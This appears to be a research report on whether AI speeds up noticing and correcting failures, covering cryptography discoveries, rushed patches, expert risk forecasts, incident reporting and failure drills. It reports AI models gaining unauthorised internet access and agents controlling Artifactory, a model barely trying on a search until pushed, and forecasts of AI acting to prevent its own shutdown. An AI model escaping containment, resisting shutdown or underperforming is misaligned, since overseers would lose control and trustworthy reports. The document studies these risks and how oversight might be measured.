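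These measures have not ended the problem. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause covered far more of its work than the one in early July, when the company restarted its security tests two days after finding that agents controlled Artifactory. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the systems that contain them.

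## Field evidence that AI helps find and trace failures

Hugging Face's responders used AI to reconstruct a break-in within hours. Other investigators have used it to explain a choice an intelligence agency made in the 1990s, to test a signature scheme before anyone adopted it, and to search everyday software for flaws. How much AI helps correction depends on whether people can check its findings and act on them.

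### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Browsers, banks and phones use *digital signatures* to check that a message or website is genuine. One common type relies on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose exact details all users share. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of curves for this purpose. Part of each curve's definition came from putting a *seed*, a string of 160 bits, through a scrambling function. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had supplied the seeds without explaining how it chose them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

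The scrambling makes it impractical to pick a curve and work backwards to a seed. But the NSA could have tried a huge number of seeds and kept one that gave a curve it secretly knew how to break. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how easily an attacker who had chosen the standard curve could break the encryption. The suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA had put a hidden weakness into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

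According to the best available story, Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Nobody remembered the exact words, and Solinas died in early 2023. That year, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original sentences.

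Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from sentences. The generator took its starting value from the computer's clock.

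In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes confirming this with his own version of the procedure. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, for example, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the five main curves.

The clock matters because it left the NSA with few options. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, which makes about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying method anyone had described for rigging the curves relied on 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery completely rules that method out. Even if the NSA had known of a weakness that affected one curve in a trillion, its chance of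 finding such a curve among a billion would have been about 1 in 1,000.

The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to account for this. The result shows only that the NSA didn't rig these curves in the way people feared, not that elliptic curves in general are secure.

This is unusually good evidence that AI can help trace a cause, because anyone can rerun the calculation without having to trust Claude, Anthropic or the NSA. It also shows that tracing can confirm that a system is sound as well as find faults, which matters if people might otherwise abandon something that works. But most specialists already trusted the curves, and nobody had to change anything as a result. It is also a single success, and companies have little reason to announce the old puzzles their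 models failed to solve.

For the share of failures that disable correction, the most important limitation is that the evidence had survived. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and people had looked for the wrong explanation. Claude's success with the seeds gives little reason to think that AI could trace a failure when the failing system has overwritten the investigator's logs.

### Catching a flaw before anyone depends on it

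AI can also find faults that nobody suspected. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The team that designed it included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

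Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had used before. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

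Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could act this quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK, so the decision was theirs alone and no one had to replace anything. Human reviewers also find serious flaws late in such competitions. They broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. With Claude, a non-specialist found the HAWK attack in days, when experts hadn't found it in two years.

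A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Anthropic also asked Claude for a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. At first Claude barely tried, and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a few messages telling it to look for something new, it worked for three more days and found the central idea of an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best one known. The attack works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, so full AES is unaffected. A company that accepted Claude's first answer would have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find. To know how much a failed search should reassure them, testers would need to run the same search on systems with known flaws.

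Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Claude developed the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If Claude produced one such result a week and each took the pair four weeks to check, they would have 39 unchecked results after a year. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a secret key.

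### Alarms that people have to check by hand

An attack on HAWK is easier to check than most alarms. When software warns that a patient may have sepsis, somebody has to examine the patient. The sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases in practice also raised many false alarms. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported comparing its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The tool raised an alert in 6,971 of them, but only 843 (12%) of those patients had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients.

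That tool was far simpler than today's AI, so the study is weak evidence of how well a current system would do. But false alarms are a problem for any system that monitors for rare events. If one operation in 10,000 is a serious failure, and a monitor catches 99% of serious failures but wrongly flags 1% of normal operations, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Staff who have checked dozens of false alarms may dismiss a real one.

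A second, independent check can help a great deal. If it also catches 99% of failures and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, about half of the alarms that pass both checks will be real. A second copy of the same model wouldn't be independent.

### Software flaws and the rush to fix them

AI can often both find software flaws and write the fixes. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 of them (77%) and fixed 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a fix. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote fixes for 11.

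In ordinary use, the software's maintainers have to review and release a fix (a *patch*), and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The figures show that a large company can greatly increase its output of fixes, but they don't show how many of the flaws AI found or how many customers installed the fixes.

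Its customers may find it harder to keep up. If an organisation spent ten minutes checking each fix, 170 fixes would take one person 28 hours. Checking 1,400 would take nearly six working weeks, and the next update would be due after four weeks. The alternatives are to hire more people, automate the checks, or install fixes without testing them properly.

Untested fixes can cause failures of their own. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. He said that patching after an urgent October alert about PHP flaws had left some systems unable to restart properly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips,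 Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that AI had helped find those flaws.

The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logging in put the most strain on the network. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said that Clayton's explanation was correct and that classified national security work had continued. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November. The rush to repair one weakness had damaged a system that people might need in an emergency, but only for about three days.

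How far AI was responsible is less clear. Matishak reported that nobody outside the agency knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the outage. Three anonymous sources said Wall Street executives had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused other outages that week. Microsoft blamed its outage on a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI wasn't the cause. The government found no sign that the outages were connected. So the NSA's outage is the only one an official has publicly tied to the patching.

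### Attackers use the same discoveries

An organisation could avoid such outages by testing each patch for longer, but meanwhile it would remain open to attack. In its 2024 annual study of data breaches, the American telecommunications company Verizon looked at flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the affected systems. The median time before someone detected widespread attempts to exploit such a flaw was 5 days.

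These figures predate today's most capable models, which could speed up both attackers and defenders. Attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe. Releasing a patch can therefore help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

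However, on these figures, defenders would gain more from installing patches faster than they would lose from faster attacks, because attackers have much less time left to save once a patch is out. If AI cut the attackers' 5 days to zero, a typical system would be exposed for 55 days instead of 50. If AI helped organisations test and install patches in 10 days, the exposure would fall to 5 days. If both happened, it would fall to 10 days.

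The comparison is much less favourable to defenders when attackers find a flaw first, because no patch exists and the defenders may not know they need one. Against such flaws, AI helps defenders most by finding them before attackers do. Defenders' deeper access to their own systems helps less with open-source software such as PHP, which anyone can inspect, and doesn't help if they lack the money or staff to run the search.

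### Errors in papers and in the news

AI could also strengthen correction by letting more people check what others have published. Bianchi, Zou and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having OpenAI's GPT-5 search published AI research papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer, but not accurate enough for anyone to publish the tool's findings unchecked.

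After a mistake is confirmed, authors and journals still have to correct the paper, and they were slow to do so long before AI could flag errors. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues examined 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and found suspicious duplicated images in 782. Five years after she reported them, journals had not corrected or retracted most of the papers. An AI tool that found ten times as many errors might mainly add to the journals' backlog. It could still help readers if they could see the confirmed errors without waiting for the journal to act.

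Fact-checking of news has a similar gap between finding an error and changing what people believe. In a randomised experiment that DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, people judged political headlines with or without fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

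Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. How people receive the correction also matters, since the dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories addressed each person's own reasons, whereas a fact-check gives everyone the same verdict. Neither experiment shows whether AI helps the public expose a failure that a government or company is trying to hide. To expose one, somebody has to obtain evidence that the organisation hasn't published.

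### Findings that only a few people can see

Some of AI's most important findings are now secret, so outsiders can't check them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

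The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working attack before anyone could defend against it would help criminals and hostile governments. But it also means that most cryptographers can't judge how serious the problem is. By contrast, when Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods on 30 November, independent cryptographers could examine it and said it wasn't practical, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). When the government and technology companies issued warnings about the secret findings that week, even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply as investors tried to make sense of it.

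In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosure when people need time to protect systems already in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

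The argument is strongest if rivals are close to making the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. If rivals were years behind, slowing the research would harm defenders less, though defenders would also learn of the danger later. In either case, defenders could have more people check an attack without publishing it, for example by letting a small group of independent cryptographers examine it in confidence. The group could tell the public how urgent the threat was, and its members would be less likely than the companies' own staff to share the same assumptions.

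Even people who know what is wrong need time to repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027. These leading AI companies will therefore need up to seven months, although their most critical systems should be ready sooner. A hospital with old equipment may have to wait for each supplier to provide an update, then find a time to install it without interrupting care.

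Some of the damage from a broken encryption method would also be permanent. Anyone who has already copied encrypted messages could read them once they could break the method, and switching to a better method would protect only later messages. Finding the weakness early reduces this loss only to the extent that people act on the warning.

### Which steps AI has made faster

The evidence is strongest for noticing and tracing failures. Claude found a flaw that expert reviewers had missed and an explanation that people had sought for years, and others could confirm both answers by running a calculation. The evidence is weaker where people have to investigate each alarm themselves. AI can write patches in under an hour, but it has not been shown to get them installed safely across thousands of organisations. AI did not shorten the time people needed to authorise a response in any of these cases.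 HAWK's designers decided within a day of publication because they had little to lose by withdrawing it, while journals can take years over a decision that requires no new technology.

When slow noticing and tracing make a response too late, speeding them up would lower the share of failures that disable correction, as long as the failure leaves the evidence intact. Finding flaws early prevents failures altogether, so it could raise or lower the share depending on which failures it prevents. If HAWK had become a standard, a flaw in it could have exposed millions of systems at once, including some that people would need in order to respond. Preventing failures like that would lower the share, but preventing mostly repairable failures would raise it.

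## Expert forecasts and the data that could test them

Nobody has counted how many severe AI failures disabled correction, so estimates of that share have to start from opinion. Evidence on catastrophic AI risk in general still comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), although media reports of AI incidents rose overall between January 2020 and August 2026.

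### What forecasters expected in 2022

The most detailed forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-range questions. They estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. Extinction ends the capacity to correct anything, so dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to be permanent.

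The table gives median forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The AI forecasts come from publications by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, the nuclear forecasts from the institute, and the pathogen forecasts from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
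|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one, but their ratio was about ten times as high for AI. Their written arguments may explain the difference. A nuclear war would probably spare remote places and much of the Southern Hemisphere, whereas some forecasters thought an AI system might act in advance to prevent people from shutting it down. Others replied that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places.

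AI looks less unusual in the experts' figures. Biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a higher ratio than AI experts gave AI, though only seven biorisk experts answered.

The superforecasters' ratio for AI also rises with time, from 1% for catastrophes by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. We would expect this if more advanced AI made catastrophes harder to reverse. But their ratio for nuclear weapons rises too, from 0.2% to 1.9%, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI.

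### Why the ratios are not the disabling share

A ratio of two medians isn't a conditional probability. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.1% and 2%. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 5%. But none of the forecasters puts the probability of extinction given catastrophe at 5%. Their conditional probabilities are 50%, 1% and 10%, with a median of 10%.

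The ratio also depends heavily on which forecasters are included. The institute scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Among the best fifth by this measure, the ratio for AI was only 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, although this group included just five AI experts.

The wording of the questions may also have inflated the ratios. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when answering in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but a further comment pointed out that this doesn't show how much less. Even a small effect would matter, because it would distort the smaller number proportionally more. If answering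 in percentages had added 0.2 percentage points to both of the superforecasters' figures for AI, the ratio without that effect would be 9% instead of 18%.

The definitions of catastrophe and extinction leave out most of what the disabling share covers. A failure that kills 100,000 people is severe but far below the threshold for catastrophe. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would disable correction without causing human extinction. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe could therefore be much lower than the share of catastrophes that end correction, and it doesn't cover smaller failures.

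A follow-up survey came closer to the relevant comparison by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The survey had no matching question about catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether participants thought advanced AI would make catastrophes more frequent, harder to survive, or both.

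These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Later forecasts

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters debated for four months without either group materially changing the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall, so their accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

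In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on the forecasting website Metaculus, 309 forecasters estimated a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. The corresponding estimates were 5% for a nuclear catastrophe (196 forecasters) and 7% for a biological one (166 forecasters).

This matches the superforecasters' view that AI catastrophes would more often be permanent. However, the AI figure is unstable. An undated copy of the question shows 68% from 226 forecasters. The question is due to close at the end of 2099, so few of them can expect to learn whether they were right.

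More recent surveys have asked about nearer or broader outcomes, but their questions don't isolate the share of severe failures that would disable correction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

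These percentages are much higher than the tournament's partly because the threshold is much lower. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". This scale mixes outcomes that the disabling share separates, since a million deaths might leave every court and laboratory working, while lock-in could end correction without killing many people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may belong in the same category as far more than a million deaths.

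In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports the results of putting nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event, who gave an average of 50.5% before the discussion began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Neither survey covered severe failures that people could recover from, so we can't use the results to compare the chances of permanent and recoverable failures.

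The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that answers questions about AI catastrophes, smaller AI disasters and democratic backsliding. Such a panel could estimate the disabling share if it answered a more specific question. For example, suppose an AI failure kills at least 100 people before 2030. What is the chance that, a year later, independent investigators still can't establish the cause, or nobody can stop the system or restore what it damaged? The same people could then answer the same question about a failure of equal size that didn't involve AI. Both forecasts could be checked within a few years if such failures occurred.

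### Oversight as the last layer of safety

Forecasters can also break the problem into steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI:

- *Technical plateau*: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- *Cultural plateau*: people ban research into such powerful AI.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
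- *Oversight*: powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They treat these as layers of safety, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. The last term, the chance that oversight fails once dangerous AI exists, is closest to the disabling share, because oversight is largely the ability to notice and stop a failure.

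The philosophers illustrate the method with imaginary people. An optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance calculates 66%. In their examples, the chance that the oversight layer fails ranges from 10% to 90%. They chose these numbers to show how the calculation works, so the range isn't evidence about the true figure.

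They do argue that oversight is unlikely to last, because every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human reviewer or an off-switch, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. This is a good reason to doubt that oversight could protect people for the millennia they consider, but over ten years the same risk adds up to only about 1%. The argument also provides little evidence about the share of severe failures that disable correction, because even a small, constant share would eventually produce a disabling failure if severe failures kept happening.

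Other objections from Cappelen and colleagues relate more directly to the share of failures that disable correction. People could use AI to improve safety, but the researchers expect danger and safety to advance unevenly, so that new abilities sometimes arrive before anyone can control them. During those periods, a larger proportion of failures might be uncorrectable. They also argue that reliable oversight would tempt developers to build more powerful systems until the oversight was no longer reliable.

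Preventing an accident could make a worse one more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They accept that accidents often don't lead to bans, since cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. People can also learn from smaller failures. OpenAI changed its rules for stopping tests after the Hugging Face breach, which did modest damage.

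### What incident reports should record

Better reports of real failures would reduce the need for expert opinion. Gruetzemacher's scheme for classifying catastrophes shows how to organise them. It classifies containment measures by severity, separately from whether people can regain control at all. He suggests judging a recovery by criteria that include its speed and whether it preserves a functioning government and people's future choices. An incident report for a hospital or a bank could make the same separation.

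| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Direct damage | Deaths, injuries and financial loss, whether or not anyone repaired them |
| Noticing | When the failure began, when someone noticed, and whether that was staff, a victim, an outsider or software |
| Evidence | Which logs survived, and whether the failing system could have altered them |
| Authority | Who could order a stop, how long they took, and whether anyone obeyed |
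| Repair | What people had restored after a day, a month and a year |
| Reason for any lasting loss | Whether correction was impossible, too expensive, or possible but refused |

The last two fields would prevent some common mistakes. PocketOS's data looked permanently lost for a few days, so a report filed on the first day would have misclassified the failure. A company that declines to fix an error could also be mistaken for one that can't fix it.

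Investigators can't reliably fill in such fields from news stories afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* divides incidents into only two levels of autonomy, partly because reports rarely say whether an agent needed approval, ran in the background or could act beyond its task. Someone with access to the organisation has to record these details at the time.

Some laws already require reports. The *Loss of Control Playbook* notes that California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. They don't have to report who noticed the failure or whether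 the logs survived. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a breach that only exposed data wouldn't qualify as a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A shorter deadline produces an earlier warning, but it makes a follow-up report more important, because people may not know for weeks whether they can repair the damage.

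The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies. Under the code of practice that many of them have signed, a report should include when the incident started and ended, the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. The code also requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. A regulator could estimate some response times from these reports, but would still need to ask whether the failure damaged the evidence or anyone's authority to act.

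All three sets of rules apply mainly to AI developers. A hospital that can no longer work without its diagnostic AI might have nothing to report under any of them until a patient was harmed.

### Estimating the failures that nobody reported

Some failures will be missing from even the best reports. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If half are, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

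Incident databases allow a similar estimate. Wang and colleagues took 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database and 16 from the other, and found 6 in both. The first database had therefore caught 6 of the second's 16, or 37.5%. If it caught the same share of all such incidents, the total would be

20 ÷ 0.375 = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

The two databases together had 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both.

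This calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other incident to be in the second. Both databases rely on news coverage, so they tend to include the same well-known failures and miss the same obscure ones. That makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, and the estimate of 53 too low. Other errors make the estimate too high. For example, if a system is an "agent" in one database's title and a "chatbot" in the other's, a search of titles would miss the match.

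The larger collection shows that the method is unstable. The researchers found only 29 duplicates among the 979 records they first retrieved. The same formula then gives a total of more than 7,000 incidents, over seven times the number retrieved, whereas the small sample implied a total less than twice the number seen. Better record matching and the databases' different focuses might each explain some of the difference.

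Matching the two databases cannot reveal failures that neither could have recorded. Suppose there are 100 severe failures, of which 40 destroy the evidence that they happened. Each database independently records half of the other 60, so each has 30 and they share 15. The formula gives an estimate of 60, which is the correct number of failures that left evidence but leaves out the 40 that matter most.

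Researchers therefore need sources that don't depend on news or on the failing organisation. Insurers learn of losses when customers make claims, and banks hold payment records that a hospital's AI can't alter. Confidential reports from staff could reveal failures that never reached a journalist. With three or more sources, researchers could test whether some tend to record the same incidents. But the estimate will still omit failures that no source can detect.

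### How many severe failures a comparison needs

Even perfect records would contain few severe failures. If a share p of severe failures disable correction, researchers who examine n severe failures have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding none that did. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if they find none, 3/n is roughly the highest share still reasonably consistent with the evidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Some of the tournament's forecasters used it to estimate the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, since none had ever happened.

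After 30 severe failures without a disabling one, the upper limit on the share of severe failures that disable correction is about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 severe failures without a disabling one. A government that had recovered from all of its first 30 severe AI failures would therefore still have no good reason to assume it would recover from the next 30.

Finding out whether AI *raises* the share takes more data, because researchers must compare failures that involve advanced AI with failures that don't. The table shows how many of each they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

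| Share without advanced AI | Share with advanced AI | Severe failures needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | About 35 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,200 |

A sixfold rise would therefore be detectable fairly soon, but a doubling could go undetected for decades. If each group had ten severe failures a year, collecting 435 per group would take more than 43 years, and by then the AI systems would have little in common with those at the start.

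The numbers also hold only if the failures are independent. If one faulty model causes failures at five companies, all five may be recoverable or all may be disabling for the same reason, so they provide less information than five unrelated failures. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 between failures in the same group, researchers would need three times as many failures, or about 1,300 on each side.

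Lowering the threshold for severity would produce more cases, but results from small failures might not apply to large ones. A large company can rebuild a lost database using methods that wouldn't let a country rebuild a lost government. Waiting for enough severe failures would be worse, because each one does great damage and a disabling one might make further study impossible. Most of the evidence will have to come from events that people stage or catch in time.

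### Planted faults and shutdown drills

A drill can create many failures without doing real harm. At airports, software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, so supervisors know how many each screener catches. Netflix engineers wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that switches off the company's servers at random so that staff find weaknesses while they are ready to fix them.

Researchers could test how AI affects correction by giving teams a working copy of a hospital's booking system, for example, and planting a fault that corrupts its records and some of its logs. They would measure how long each team took to notice the fault, find its cause, get permission to stop the system, and restore the data. An AI agent would run the system for half of the teams, and ordinary software would run it for the rest. Some teams in each half would have AI tools to help them investigate.

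Suppose the teams fail to recover this often:

| | No AI tools | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 20% | 10% |
| AI agent | 40% | 25% |

AI tools help in both rows. But an organisation that adopts AI for everything moves from 20% to 25%, so its failures become slightly harder to correct overall. A study that tested only the tools or only the agent would have missed this. The heart-sound trial had a similar gap because it didn't compare the failing AI with a failing older instrument.

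A study of drills would need far fewer cases than a study of real failures if the failure rates are this high. Researchers would need about 80 drills in each group to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 40% one. They would need even fewer if they compared teams' times, since every drill gives a time, even when the team succeeds.

Separate drills should test how managers use their authority to shut a system down. A manager would receive evidence of a serious fault, without knowing it was staged, and would have to decide whether to stop a system that customers were using. Observers would intervene just before the stop took effect. The drill should measure how long the manager takes to order the stop, since carrying it out can now take less than a minute. These drills can't be run too often, because too many false emergencies could teach managers to ignore real ones.

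Drills measure how often correction fails after a particular fault, and the disabling share also depends on how common each fault is. Imagine that accidental data losses make up 70% of severe failures, intrusions 25%, and corrupted monitoring 5%. In drills, teams fail to recover from these faults 2%, 10% and 60% of the time. The overall share is then

(0.70 × 2%) + (0.25 × 10%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 6.9%

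Corrupted monitoring, the rarest fault, contributes 3 of the 6.9 percentage points. If it actually made up 10% of severe failures and accidental losses made up 65%, the share would be 9.8%. Incident reports are also more likely to miss it than any other fault, so drills can't replace the records. Drill designers can plant only faults they have thought of, and organisations that volunteer for drills are probably better prepared than most.

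Near misses would help to correct for this, because nobody designs them. They are also much more common than severe failures. For each one, investigators could record whether the system reached the logs, backups or administrator accounts before somebody stopped it. If agents reached the backups in 2% of near misses one year and 8% the next, coupling would be getting tighter, even if every incident ended well.

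But near misses can't directly show what share of failures disable correction, because people caught each of them in time. Judging how close each came to disaster is also partly guesswork. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament tried to estimate nuclear risk by listing Cold War near misses and assigning a probability that each would have led to war. Some teams concluded that the results were very subjective.

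### Testing whether an organisation can work without its AI

Dependence on AI builds up too slowly to measure in a one-afternoon drill. In a *withdrawal test*, an organisation would switch off its AI for a planned period and record how much essential work people could still do.

Suppose a hospital must read at least 100 urgent scans a day, and with AI it reads 200. In a first test, its doctors read 120 without AI. Two years later, they read only 80. The hospital still reads 200 scans a day with the same AI, but it can no longer switch the AI off safely. It would have missed this change if it had tested only once. It could train more doctors or give some of them regular practice without AI, then repeat the test.

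The test should last long enough that staff can't rely on temporary substitutes. They can work overtime or postpone difficult cases until the AI returns for a day, but not for a month. They may also turn to AI tools on their own phones, as some Italians apparently did when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT. For safety, a hospital could start with one department and keep a second team ready to take over. It could choose the departments and dates at random so managers couldn't pick a quiet week.

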